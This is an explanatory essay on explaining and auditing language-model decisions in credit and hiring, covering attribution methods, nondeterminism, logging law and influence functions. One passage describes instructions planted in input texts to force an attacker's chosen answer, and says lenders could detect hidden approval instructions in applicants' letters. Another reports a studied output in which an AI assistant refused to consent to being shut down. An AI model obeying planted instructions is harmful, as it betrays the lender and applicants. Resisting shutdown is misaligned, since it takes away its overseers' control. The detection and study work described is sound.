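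The number to explain is easiest to define if the lender tells the model to answer "deny" or "approve". Suppose the model gives these words probabilities of 88% and 12%. The log-odds of refusal are log(0.88/0.12), or about 2.0, and any value above zero means refusal is the more likely answer. If the model writes a memo instead, the auditor can use the probability of the whole memo or of one statement in it. That is a different question, because a sentence in the letter can change the wording of a refusal without making refusal more likely.

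Absence is harder to define for text than for numbers. In the scoring model, the lender could replace the applicant's 90% credit use with the average approved applicant's 30%, but a sentence has no average to replace it with. If the auditor deletes the sentence about the late payment, the model may treat the applicant as someone with a clean record or as someone who didn't mention the subject. Some researchers fill the gap with a placeholder or another model's guess, and others block the model's access to the passage. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, note that the field has no consensus on how to reduce the weight of a piece of text.

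### Deleting passages

The most direct method is to delete one unit of the input, such as a sentence or token, run the model again and record how much the output changes. Repeating this for every unit takes 20 extra runs for 20 sentences and 400 for 400 tokens, so long documents require a lot of computation. Liaw and colleagues developed a way to estimate the results of all these single deletions using a number of runs that depends on the required accuracy, not the length of the text. Halving the permitted error roughly doubles the number of runs. Their guarantee holds only if the effects of deleting several units together are limited in a particular way, and the method needs access to the model's internal calculations. They tested it on a model with about a billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

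Deleting one sentence at a time shows its effect only when the rest of the letter is present. Shapley values also cover incomplete letters, because they average a sentence's effect over every order in which the sentences could be added. But 20 sentences have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets, and each needs a run of the language model, so auditors sample random orders instead. They shuffle the sentences, start with an empty letter and restore the sentences one at a time in that order, recording how the output changes each time. With 200 shuffles, this takes about 4,000 runs, and halving the random error takes four times as many. As with unlikely combinations of credit features, the model may be unreliable on partial letters that no applicant would send.

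ContextCite needs far fewer runs. It works as follows:

1. Make a few dozen versions of the text, keeping or deleting each sentence at random.
2. For each version, calculate the log-odds that the model would produce its original response.
3. Fit a linear formula that predicts these log-odds from which sentences were present, using a type of regression that sets most weights to zero.
4. Use the remaining weights as the sentences' scores.

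This method applies LIME's approach to text, using the linear formula as a surrogate for the model. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed only 32 versions for a text of 98 sentences, because a statement usually depended on only a handful of sentences. That is often true when one passage answers the question. The assumption fits less well when a refusal results from many small details in a letter.

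The researchers tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, covering question answering and news summaries. Using 32 versions of each input with different sentences removed, ContextCite matched or beat methods that need less computation at finding sentences whose removal made the original response less likely. This is a reasonable test of whether the scores predict the effects of deleting sentences, but it can't show whether deletion is the right way to measure reliance.

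### Integrated gradients

Deletion tests a model without looking inside it. An auditor with white-box access, meaning access to the model's parameters and internal activity, can instead calculate the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each input. The gradient can mislead on its own, because an output may rise as an input grows and then level off. Once the output is level, the gradient is zero, even if the input caused the whole rise.

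Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this by adding up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline to the actual input:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

F is the model's output, x the actual input and x′ the baseline. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves from the baseline to its actual value. In the lender's original formula, the gradient for credit use is −3 everywhere, so its attribution is −3 × (0.9 − 0.3) = −1.8, the same shortfall as before. As with Shapley values, the attributions add up to the total gap in output, F(x) − F(x′). In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, though Sundararajan and colleagues needed up to 1,000 for a translation model.

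A language model converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it. The auditor applies the formula to those numbers and adds up the results for each token. The usual baseline is a list of zeros, which Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge does not correspond to any valid text. The points along the path between the baseline and the actual input do not correspond to valid text either.

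They also proved that the straight path is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance, so the method still rests on assumptions. Suppose a lender caps a loan at the lower of two limits, one based on income and one on collateral. If the income limit rises from 0 to 1 and the collateral limit from 0 to 3, the cap rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients attributes the whole rise to the income limit, while Shapley values attribute half to each limit. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use the same numbers, call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

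### Do attention weights explain anything?

Language models also produce attention weights, the proportions in which a model combines information from other tokens when it processes a token. These weights look like an attribution, and software can display them as highlights on the letter without running the model again.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested highlights based on attention weights in small recurrent networks, an older kind of language model. On movie reviews, they ranked words by attention and by how much deleting each word changed the prediction. The two rankings had a correlation of only about 0.3. They then looked for other attention weights that gave the same prediction. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was". They argued that if both highlights fit the output equally well,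 neither shows what caused it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's evidence of weak correlation but disputed their second experiment. Jain and Wallace had replaced the attention weights separately for each review, after training, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce the alternatives. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to make similar predictions with different attention weights, the weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had. In three of four tasks, they were also much less useful than the originals for guiding a simpler model. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can provide an explanation, even if other explanations are possible.

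That defence is weaker when the explanation is for a refused applicant rather than a researcher. Regulation B requires lenders to state the factors they actually considered, so giving one of several possible explanations of the decision is not enough.

The highlights are harder to interpret in today's models. A model with 3 billion parameters can have 28 layers with 24 sets of attention weights each, or 672 sets, and someone has to decide how to combine them. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) describes the dispute as unresolved and notes that the early studies mostly covered text classifiers. Models like those behind chatbots also tend to put a lot of attention on the first tokens, whatever they mean, a pattern that *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) calls an attention sink. A highlighted letter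 could therefore emphasize the opening words of the lender's instructions.

In the ContextCite tests, adding up the attention weights worked almost as well as ContextCite on one model and poorly on another. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) got reliable results in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* by using deletions to learn how much each set of weights should count. Attention can be a substitute for deletion that takes less computation, once someone has checked it against deletion on the same model.

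### When two sentences state the same fact

Deletion also has a serious weakness. Suppose sentence A in the letter is "I am using 90% of my credit limit", and sentence B, two paragraphs later, is "My cards are nearly full". An auditor tries every combination of deletions.

| Version of the letter | Log-odds of refusal |
|---|---|
| Full letter | 2.0 |
| Without A | 1.8 |
| Without B | 1.9 |
| Without A and B | −0.5 |

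Deleting both sentences A and B lowers the log-odds by 2.5 and changes the recommendation to approval. Deleting them one at a time gives A a score of 0.2 and B a score of 0.1, which makes credit use look almost irrelevant, because either sentence is enough to keep the log-odds high.

Shapley values add up to the total effect of the two sentences. A adds 2.4 if the auditor restores it first and 0.2 if B is already there, which averages 1.3. B adds 2.3 or 0.1, which averages 1.2. These values show the auditor that both sentences matter, but not that either alone would have been enough for a refusal. A linear surrogate fitted to these four versions by ordinary regression has the same weights, 1.3 and 1.2. For the letter with both sentences removed, it predicts log-odds of 0.05, which is a refusal, although the model would approve.

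Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, worry about the opposite mistake, in which repetition makes a claim seem to have several independent sources. Their score counts only the information a passage adds to the rest of the text. In their illustration, two people give the same directions to a café, and the first should get the credit. But they prove that exact duplicates both score zero. The applicant had mentioned the main reason for her refusal twice, so this score would remove it from the list.

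A better solution is to score combinations. Testing every pair in a 20-sentence letter takes only 190 runs, but a text of 128 sentences has 341,376 groups of three. *SPEX* (2025) searches such groups efficiently by assuming that few of them matter. In one text of that length, it identified the three sentences that people had marked as jointly important. The auditor can also group the sentences that state the same fact and delete them together, which would give credit use its full 2.5. This works only if the group is complete, because a sentence left in the text, such as "I can barely cover the minimum payments", might convey enough of the same fact to hide the effect again.

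### Attribution through the model's reasoning

Many language models write out some reasoning before they answer, and that text becomes part of the input for the answer. A sentence in the letter can therefore affect the decision indirectly, through this reasoning. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, December 2025) presents a method called CAGE that traces these indirect effects.

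CAGE first uses an existing attribution method to score how much each sentence the model writes depends on every earlier sentence, including the model's own. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. Suppose "deny" depends 30% on the applicant's sentence about her late payment and 70% on a sentence the model wrote, "Her credit use is a concern". If the model's sentence depends 90% on what she wrote about credit use and 10% on the late payment, credit use gets 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of the total and the late payment gets 30% + 7% = 37%. Older methods count only the direct link, so they would report the late payment alone. For a whole text, with the direct shares in a table A, CAGE adds up paths of every length:

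$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

where I is the identity matrix.

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with the direct-link approach on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using five attribution methods. One test used school maths problems with irrelevant sentences added, and measured coverage, the proportion of the original sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the attribution. CAGE had better coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40%. Its best average score was 0.635, so on average more than a third of the original sentences still fell outside that range.

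The coverage test assumes that the model used every original sentence about equally. If the model ignored one as a shortcut, a faithful attribution would score lower for showing this. Coverage is therefore closer to a test of plausibility, and the other tests are better evidence of faithfulness. For those, on the maths problems and two other datasets, the researchers removed sentences in order of their attribution scores and measured how quickly the original output became less likely. CAGE did better in every comparison, by 11% to 16% on average in each set of results.

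Setting negative scores to zero is a problem for lending. If the applicant's explanation of her late payment made refusal less likely, that explanation would disappear from the account of the decision. Walker and Ewetz used the rule because, without it and the rescaling, some values grew out of control and others cancelled out.

### Influences that are not in any sentence

Some influences can't be tested by deleting a passage. If the applicant mentions the street where she lives, the model might associate it with low incomes or a particular ethnic group. Attribution could give the street name a high score, but it would not reveal the association. Colorado's draft rules would require the lender to disclose an inference of this kind. Writing style is even harder to test, because spelling and tone run through the whole letter. The auditor would have to rewrite the letter with the same facts,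 and a rewrite usually changes several things at once.

A model may also rely on information from its training. For example, a model trained on financial advice may apply the expert advice to use at most 30% of a credit limit, even if the letter doesn't mention it. If the letter does mention it, deleting the mention may not change the model's output.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested four attribution methods on 1,987 cybersecurity questions. They gave models extra training on one set of documents, then supplied three passages from that set and three from documents left out of the training. ContextCite and two other methods based on deletion tended to give lower scores after the extra training. None of the four methods could tell the two kinds of passage apart much better than chance, and the best result was 52%, compared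 with 50% for guessing.

A low score can correctly indicate that the output would have been much the same without the passage, but that doesn't mean the model ignored the passage. In tests where either the text or the model's training was enough to answer a question, *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) attributed 87.1% of the answers to the text. A model may use a passage when it is there and fall back on its training when it isn't. This is the same problem as with sentences A and B, except that the second copy is in the model's parameters, where the auditor can't simply delete it.

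### Is the problem the letter or the model?

If the lender gives the large model a form with the applicant's three numbers instead of her letter, the units are obvious again, and the auditor can replace 90% with 30% rather than leave a gap. There are only eight combinations to run, so exact Shapley values are easy to compute. This arrangement is realistic, since *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* describes a language model that assesses mortgage applications from data such as the debt-to-income ratio. But the model's background knowledge could still affect how it treats the numbers.

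Now suppose a small classifier, trained only on the lender's past letters, processes the letter. Each run takes little compute, and the classifier has no general financial knowledge. But the auditor still has to choose units and define absence, and sentences A and B can still mask each other's effect, as the two features did in the rule that refused applicants with either high credit use or a late payment. So most of the difficulty comes from free text. The large model's size and training data mainly add compute per run and knowledge from outside the letter.

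### Finding the passage behind an answer

These methods are most useful when a specific passage caused a specific statement. Suppose the model's memo says the applicant paid late three times, but her letter mentions one late payment and three credit cards. A search for a supporting passage would find nothing. ContextCite looks for whatever caused the statement, so it could point to the sentence about the cards and show the loan officer where the mistake came from.

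ContextCite can expose tampering with a model's input. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted instructions in texts to make a model give an answer chosen by an attacker. ContextCite ranked the planted passage as the most influential more than 95% of the time. A lender could use the same check to find hidden instructions to approve the loan in applicants' letters.

In both cases the auditor can check the finding by deleting the passage and running the model again. If the mistake or the planted answer disappears, that is good evidence that the passage mattered, especially if replacing the passage with neutral text has the same effect. If nothing changes, the passage may have been irrelevant, or another sentence or the model's training may have made up for its absence.

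## Can a large model's decision be rerun and reconstructed?

Deleting a sentence and rerunning the model is a fair test only if the model would give the same answer twice with the sentence left in. The lender's scoring formula would, but a language model can give two different answers to the same letter within a minute. By the time the applicant complains, the model, its instructions and the documents it used may all have changed.

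### Sampling and temperature

Some of the variation is deliberate. The software usually picks each next token at random, according to the probabilities the model has calculated. This step is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. If the model's raw score for token i is zᵢ, the token's probability at temperature T is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

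Suppose "approve" and "deny" are the only possible answers, and "approve" has a probability of 55% at temperature 1. At temperature 2 the probability falls to 52.5%, and at 0.5 it rises to 60%. At temperature zero the software picks the more likely token, so the applicant gets the loan.

At temperature 1, the chance that two runs give different decisions is 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 49.5%, almost the same as for two coin tosses. Suppose the lender runs the model once and gets "deny". The applicant's credit use and late payment may explain why her chance of approval was 55% and not 90%. But someone who sent an identical letter could have got the loan, and nothing in the letter would explain the difference. Regulation B was not written with random draws in mind. A notice that gave credit use as the reason would be right about what lowered her chances, but it would leave out the draw that decided the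 outcome.

The lender could make the draw repeatable by fixing the seed, the number from which software generates its random choices. The refusal would then be the same every time, but it would be just as arbitrary, because another seed might have led to an approval. Taking the majority of many runs works better. For this applicant, the majority of 101 runs would be "approve" about 84% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 runs more than 99.9% of the time.

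The question is harder to answer when the model writes a memo before its recommendation. The 55% is then an average over many possible memos. Some may focus on the late payment and others on her job, so the model could refuse the same letter twice for different reasons.

Auditors also need more runs. Distinguishing a 55% chance of approval from a 45% chance takes about 390 runs of each version of the letter, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. When the answer is a single word, seeing the model's probabilities would make most of those runs unnecessary. But OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, states in its *Changelog* for software developers that its GPT-6 Astra model does not provide these probabilities or accept a custom temperature. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states in its *Model deprecations* that in October 2026 it removed the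 temperature setting from the latest version of its API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests. Some other models accept the setting but ignore it, as *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found with a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A lender's log could therefore record a temperature of zero that never took effect.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

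Even at temperature zero, a model can produce different text from the same input. Computers round numbers after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1230 + 4 rounds to 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. But if the computer adds 4 + 4 first, 1230 + 8 rounds to 1240.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced differences between reruns to batching, rather than to parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, which engineers had often blamed. A server handles many customers' requests together, and its software splits up the additions differently depending on the size of the batch, which can change the results slightly. An applicant's result can therefore depend on how many other people were using the model at the time. These small differences matter only when two tokens are nearly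 tied, but after one token changes, the rest of the text can change too.

In September 2025 the lab gave an open model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

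Both birthplaces are correct, and a lender could ignore differences like that, but other differences affect the verdict. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) used two small OpenAI models as judges and measured how often repeated runs reversed their verdicts. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the reversal rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for one model, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. On one question, the second model's reversal rate was still 50% at temperature 0.

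### The price of repeatable answers

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewritten software was slower than the standard version. In a test on a smaller model, producing 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds after an improvement.

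Two open-source programs for running language models, SGLang and vLLM, now offer a repeatable mode. With a fixed seed, both can also repeat answers above temperature zero. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34% and recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the vLLM mode as a beta.

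Slowdowns can be much worse on a busy server. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that fixing the order of addition could reduce the work a server completed by up to 74%. Its alternative method, which processes each prompt separately and then pads every batch to the same size, completed 15% to 324% more work than the fixed-order method. *LLM-42* (2026) enforces repeatability only for requests that need it, so a lender could accept the slowdown for loan decisions but not for its customer service chatbot. *CoRun* guarantees identical answers only on the same hardware and software, so a lender that wants to rerun a decision in two years has to preserve both.

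A lender that uses a provider's API can't switch on these modes itself. In 2023 OpenAI introduced a seed setting that it described as "best effort", along with a fingerprint that changes when the company reconfigures its systems. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, warns that answers can vary even when the seed and fingerprint match.

Repeatable answers can also be wrong. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports more than 4,700 reruns of AI agents on three finance tasks. The smaller models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, were almost perfectly repeatable but only 20% to 42% accurate. The most advanced models were repeatable 50% to 96% of the time. A lender that chose its model for repeatability alone could end up with an inaccurate one.

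### What else can change before a rerun

A model's name does not always identify which version ran. OpenAI changed the model behind the name "chat-latest" at least four times between late June and late November 2026, and it recommends other models for commercial products. A model can also change under a more specific name. On 25 September the company fixed a bug in how two GPT-6 models processed images, kept the models' names and advised affected customers to rerun their tests. A hiring tool that used one of these models to read scanned CVs could have ranked the same candidate differently on the 24th and the 26th, and both logs would show the same model name.

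Providers also retire models. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, 16 months after the date in its full name. Anthropic has scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on 30 November, after 14 months. Requests to a retired Claude model fail. Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' parameters and hopes to make old models available again, while OpenAI may sell some customers continued access. A court might therefore still get a rerun with the provider's help. If the model is open, the lender can keep its own copy.

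The prompt may contain text that the lender never sees, such as instructions from the software vendor. The lender's software may also add relevant paragraphs from the lender's credit policy to the prompt, and that policy may later change.

Agents have more parts that can change. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic system as one that breaks a goal into smaller tasks, acts by using tools or other agents, and revises its plan in response to the results, with people checking much less often than it acts. Customers of OpenAI's service for agents can now replace an agent's tools mid-session. By default, the service also condenses the session's text in the background. If the agent bases a decision on the condensed text, a record of the original messages doesn't contain what the model read.

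Small variations accumulate when several models act in turn. If each of five steps comes out the same 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five come out the same only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Tools add more variation because a web search may return different pages next month. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that rerunning an agent with live data is a different test from rerunning it with the saved responses. A live rerun shows what the agent would do now, but an auditor needs the saved responses to reconstruct what it did originally.

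### What the record must hold

To reconstruct a decision, an auditor needs:

- the exact model version and, if the lender runs the model itself, the hardware and software
- the settings that took effect, including any seed
- everything the model read, in order, including instructions, retrieved documents and condensed text
- every request to a tool, with the full response
- every output, including text that one model passed to another
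- any cut-off or other rule that software applied afterwards
- the name of anyone who reviewed, changed or approved the result, and the time of each step.

A hypothetical agent ranks 40 candidates for a nurse manager job. Candidate 17 has a gap in her career.

| Time | Event | What the log keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:02 | A recruiter starts the ranking | Job description, instructions, model versions, settings, recruiter's name |
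| 09:00:05 | Software extracts the text of CV 17 | Original file and extracted text |
| 09:00:09 | Model A requests a web search | The query: her name and "nurse" |
| 09:00:11 | The search tool returns three pages | Full text and address of each page |
| 09:00:18 | Model A writes a profile | Full prompt and profile, which includes "no job listed 2022–2023" and "licence suspended in 2021" |
| 09:01:40 | Model B ranks the 40 profiles | All profiles in the order it received them, and the ranking, with candidate 17 in 23rd place |
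| 09:01:41 | Software sends the top ten to the recruiter | The cut-off and the list |
| 09:20:00 | The recruiter invites all ten | The invitations, and no sign that the recruiter opened CV 17 |

An auditor reads the saved pages and finds that the suspended licence belonged to another nurse with the same name. The auditor then knows where the mistake entered and that it reached the model that did the ranking. If the log had kept only the pages' addresses, the auditor could have traced the mistake only if the pages were still online and unchanged.

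To find out whether the mistake mattered, the auditor can give model B the same 40 profiles 100 times, then another 100 times without the false sentence. If candidate 17 reached the top ten in 9 of the first 100 runs and 64 of the second 100, that would be strong evidence that the sentence hurt her chances. But the auditor can run this test only while model B is still available.

### How long companies must keep records

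Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor how the system works. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, defines a substantial modification as a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that affects compliance or the system's intended purpose. Article 12 lists specific items to record only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. For credit and hiring systems, it doesn't expressly require companies to save the prompt or the pages an agent read.

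| Rule | Who keeps records | What they keep | Minimum period | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 19 | Providers of high-risk systems | Automatic logs under their control | 6 months | Postponed, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for credit and hiring |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Companies that use these systems | Automatic logs under their control | 6 months | Same postponement |
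| Regulation B, section 1002.12 | Lenders | The application, recorded information used to evaluate it, and the notice with its reasons | 25 months after the notice, or generally 12 for business credit | In force |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Vendors | Version identifiers, lists of changes and notices of important updates | 3 years after creating the record | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Companies that use the system | Records reasonably necessary to show compliance | 3 years after the decision | Applies from 1 January 2027 |

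The recorded information that Regulation B requires lenders to keep plausibly includes a model's memo and any documents it retrieved, but not the model itself. If GPT-5 recommended refusing an applicant and the lender notified her on 1 December 2025, the lender must keep the file until January 2028, more than a year after the model's shutdown. The file will show what the lender used, but without the model the lender may be unable to test whether the reason it gave her was right.

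Colorado's law deals more directly with version changes. It requires vendors to tell their customers about updates likely to materially affect a system's outputs. These include changes to a model's parameters or default settings, but not bug fixes without such an effect. For companies that use the system, the law mentions version identifiers only as something their records "may include".

### What happened, and why

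The log of the nurse manager ranking shows that the false sentence was in model B's input and that candidate 17 came 23rd. It doesn't show that the sentence caused her rank, since the profile also mentioned her career gap, which could also explain it. The evidence of cause came from the rerun. Many logs also keep the reasoning a model wrote before its answer, but this text may not accurately describe how the model reached that answer.

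There is still a good case for basing agent compliance largely on such records. Many legal questions concern events, such as whether a person reviewed the decision or which data the system received, and an auditor can answer these from a log however large the model is. Syed and colleagues consider it a governance failure when an audit trail is too poor for an investigation. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, some trading systems already link each order to its rationale, intent or authorisation.

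The company under investigation usually keeps the log, which is a weakness because protection against tampering can reveal later edits but not events that the software never recorded. Full records also conflict with privacy. An employer that saves every CV and search result for three years will hold a lot of personal data, some of it about strangers who share a candidate's name. Where the law requires the principal reason for a decision, as Colorado's draft rules would, even a complete log may not contain it.

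## Can an output be traced to the training data?

A log of one decision begins when the applicant's letter arrives, after training has already set the parameters that lead the model to answer "deny". To learn why a late payment or a street name counts against the applicant, an auditor would need training data attribution methods, which estimate how much each training example contributed to an output.

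### The loan file and the web

A scoring model learns from a table of past borrowers. A developer who suspects that some rows are wrong, or come from a branch that treated people unfairly, can delete them, refit the model and see how the refused applicant's score changes. Even with hundreds of thousands of rows, fitting a logistic regression usually takes seconds.

A language model has no such table. OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. The institute publishes all of this text, but *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) notes that the training text of modern models is often proprietary. A lender that rents a model with proprietary training text can't list the training examples or delete one.

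Even with the full text, an auditor has to decide what counts as one example. Researchers variously use documents, sentences, or blocks of a few hundred tokens that may begin in the middle of a story. Training also happens in stages. OLMo first learned from general text and later from a much smaller set of examples chosen to make it a useful assistant, and both stages could affect whether it answers "deny".

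### What would change without one example?

The standard definition of a training example's effect is how much the output changes when the model is retrained from scratch without that example but otherwise in the same way. If the log-odds of refusing the applicant are 2.0 for the original model and 1.9 for the retrained one, the example contributed 0.1.

OLMo's developers would need 3.2 billion training runs to do this for every document. Even a single comparison is hard to interpret. Training usually starts from random parameters and uses the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models. If those differences move the log-odds by more than 0.1, the auditor learns almost nothing from one comparison and needs an average over many runs.

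The definition is also limited to removal. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes removing a document from giving it slightly less weight and from replacing the whole mixture of sources. A good estimate for one of these changes can be wrong for the others. The best-known shortcut starts from a slight change in weight, so its estimate of the effect of removal can be wrong.

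### Deriving the influence function

An influence function estimates the effect of removing an example without retraining. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, set out the derivation. Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss, a measure of the model's error, over N examples. Now give one example z a small extra weight ε:

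$$\theta^\star(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i,\theta)+\varepsilon L(z,\theta)$$

At the minimum, the slope of this whole expression is zero. That remains true as ε changes, so the parameters must move just enough to cancel the pull of the extra weight. Differentiating the condition at ε = 0 gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\varepsilon}+\nabla L(z,\theta^\star)=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{d\theta^\star}{d\varepsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^\star)$$

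Each example starts with a weight of 1/N, so removing z means setting ε to −1/N. For an output f, such as the log-odds of refusal, the estimated change is

$$\Delta f\approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(\theta^\star)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^\star)$$

The last term, ∇L, is the gradient of the loss on the example z, which measures how strongly the example pulls on each parameter. In a logistic regression, it equals the prediction error multiplied by the borrower's features. Suppose the scoring model gives two past borrowers with identical features a 17% chance of repaying. If one repaid and the other defaulted, the errors are 83 and 17 percentage points, so the gradient is about five times as large for the borrower who repaid.

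H is the Hessian, a table of numbers that describes how sharply the average loss curves as the parameters move away from the minimum. The formula uses the inverse of H because one example can shift the parameters further where the curve is shallow and the other examples constrain them less. The first gradient, ∇f, measures how sensitive the output is to each parameter. If a training example mainly moves parameters that hardly matter for this applicant, its influence on her result is small.

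The mean of a list of numbers is about the simplest model that can illustrate the formula. It counts as a model with one parameter, θ, because it is the value of θ that minimises the average of ½(z − θ)² over the numbers z in the list. The mean of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30 is 10, and removing 30 lowers it to 5, a change of −5. In the formula, H and ∇f are both 1 and the gradient for 30 is 10 − 30 = −20, so the estimated change is −20/5 = −4.

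The formula is off by a fifth because it approximates a curve with a straight line. With extra weight ε on the number 30, the exact mean is (10 + 30ε)/(1 + ε), which is a curve. The influence function takes the slope of that curve at ε = 0 and extends it in a straight line to ε = −1/5, where the line and the curve differ.

With more data, removing one example is a smaller step, and the estimate improves. Suppose the list grows but its mean stays at 10.

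| Numbers in the list | True change from removing 30 | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −5 | −4 |
| 100 | −0.202 | −0.200 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.00002 | −0.00002 |

Both the error and the effect almost disappear. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) likewise notes that each example's marginal contribution shrinks in large training sets. Unlike with a mean, removing one document from a language model's training data could still matter a great deal if it is the only source of an unusual fact. But a huge number of documents imply that a late payment is a bad sign, so removing any one of them should matter little.

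### Making the formula work for large models

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) states that the formula approximates retraining only if the loss is strictly convex (shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point) and training has reached that point. A logistic regression normally meets this condition. A large neural network does not, because many different sets of parameters can fit the data equally well and developers stop training before reaching any minimum.

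Grosse and colleagues therefore start from the finished model and estimate how it would change if nudged towards fitting the training example z better, with penalties for moving away from its current parameters and outputs. An auditor can learn from this how the finished model would react to slightly more or less weight on z, but not what model training without z would have produced.

A large model's Hessian is also too big to store. The lender's scoring formula has four parameters, so its Hessian has 16 entries, while the Hessian of a model with 8 billion parameters has 64 quintillion. One solution, called K-FAC, ignores connections between layers and replaces each layer's part of the Hessian with the product of two much smaller tables. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this requires storing two tables of a million entries each instead of one with a trillion. EK-FAC, the version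 Grosse and colleagues used, also corrects the scale of the result.

The size of the gradients is another problem, because each one has as many entries as the model has parameters. Methods such as TRAK and TrackStar compress each gradient into a much shorter list by taking random combinations of its entries, which roughly preserves how similar two gradients are. The crudest methods ignore curvature and compare the gradient of a training example with that of the output.

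Other methods calculate how an example changed the parameters at the training step that used it, then trace the effect of that change through every later step. They need a record of the training run, but the model doesn't have to have reached a minimum.

### How spread out was influence in 2023?

Before Grosse and colleagues, no one had applied influence functions to a model with more than 300 million parameters. They studied four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, and scanned millions of 512-token passages for each output.

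In one output, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the output but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican bishops in colonial America. For the largest model, the top passages included a scene in which the computer Hal asks why the crew must leave and a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert. They shared few words with the output but had a similar theme.

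No single training passage had a dominant influence on an output. An influence score of 1 would mean that adding one more copy of a passage to the training data multiplied the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. For the eight outputs with plotted scores on the largest model, no passage scored above 1, and few scored above 0.1. The top passage for an answer about trading helpfulness against harmlessness scored 0.126, so another copy would make that answer about 13% more likely. On the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages (which would be 100,000 in a scan of 10 million) accounted for between 12% and 52% of all the positive influence, depending on the output.

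These figures come with large qualifications. The researchers searched only a fraction of the training text, studied the models before the later stages of training, and left negative influence out of the percentages. They also checked their estimates against the nudged model instead of a retrained one, because retraining would have cost too much. Still, the pattern fits the arithmetic of the mean for an ordinary answer with many sources.

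### Why a matching passage is not a cause

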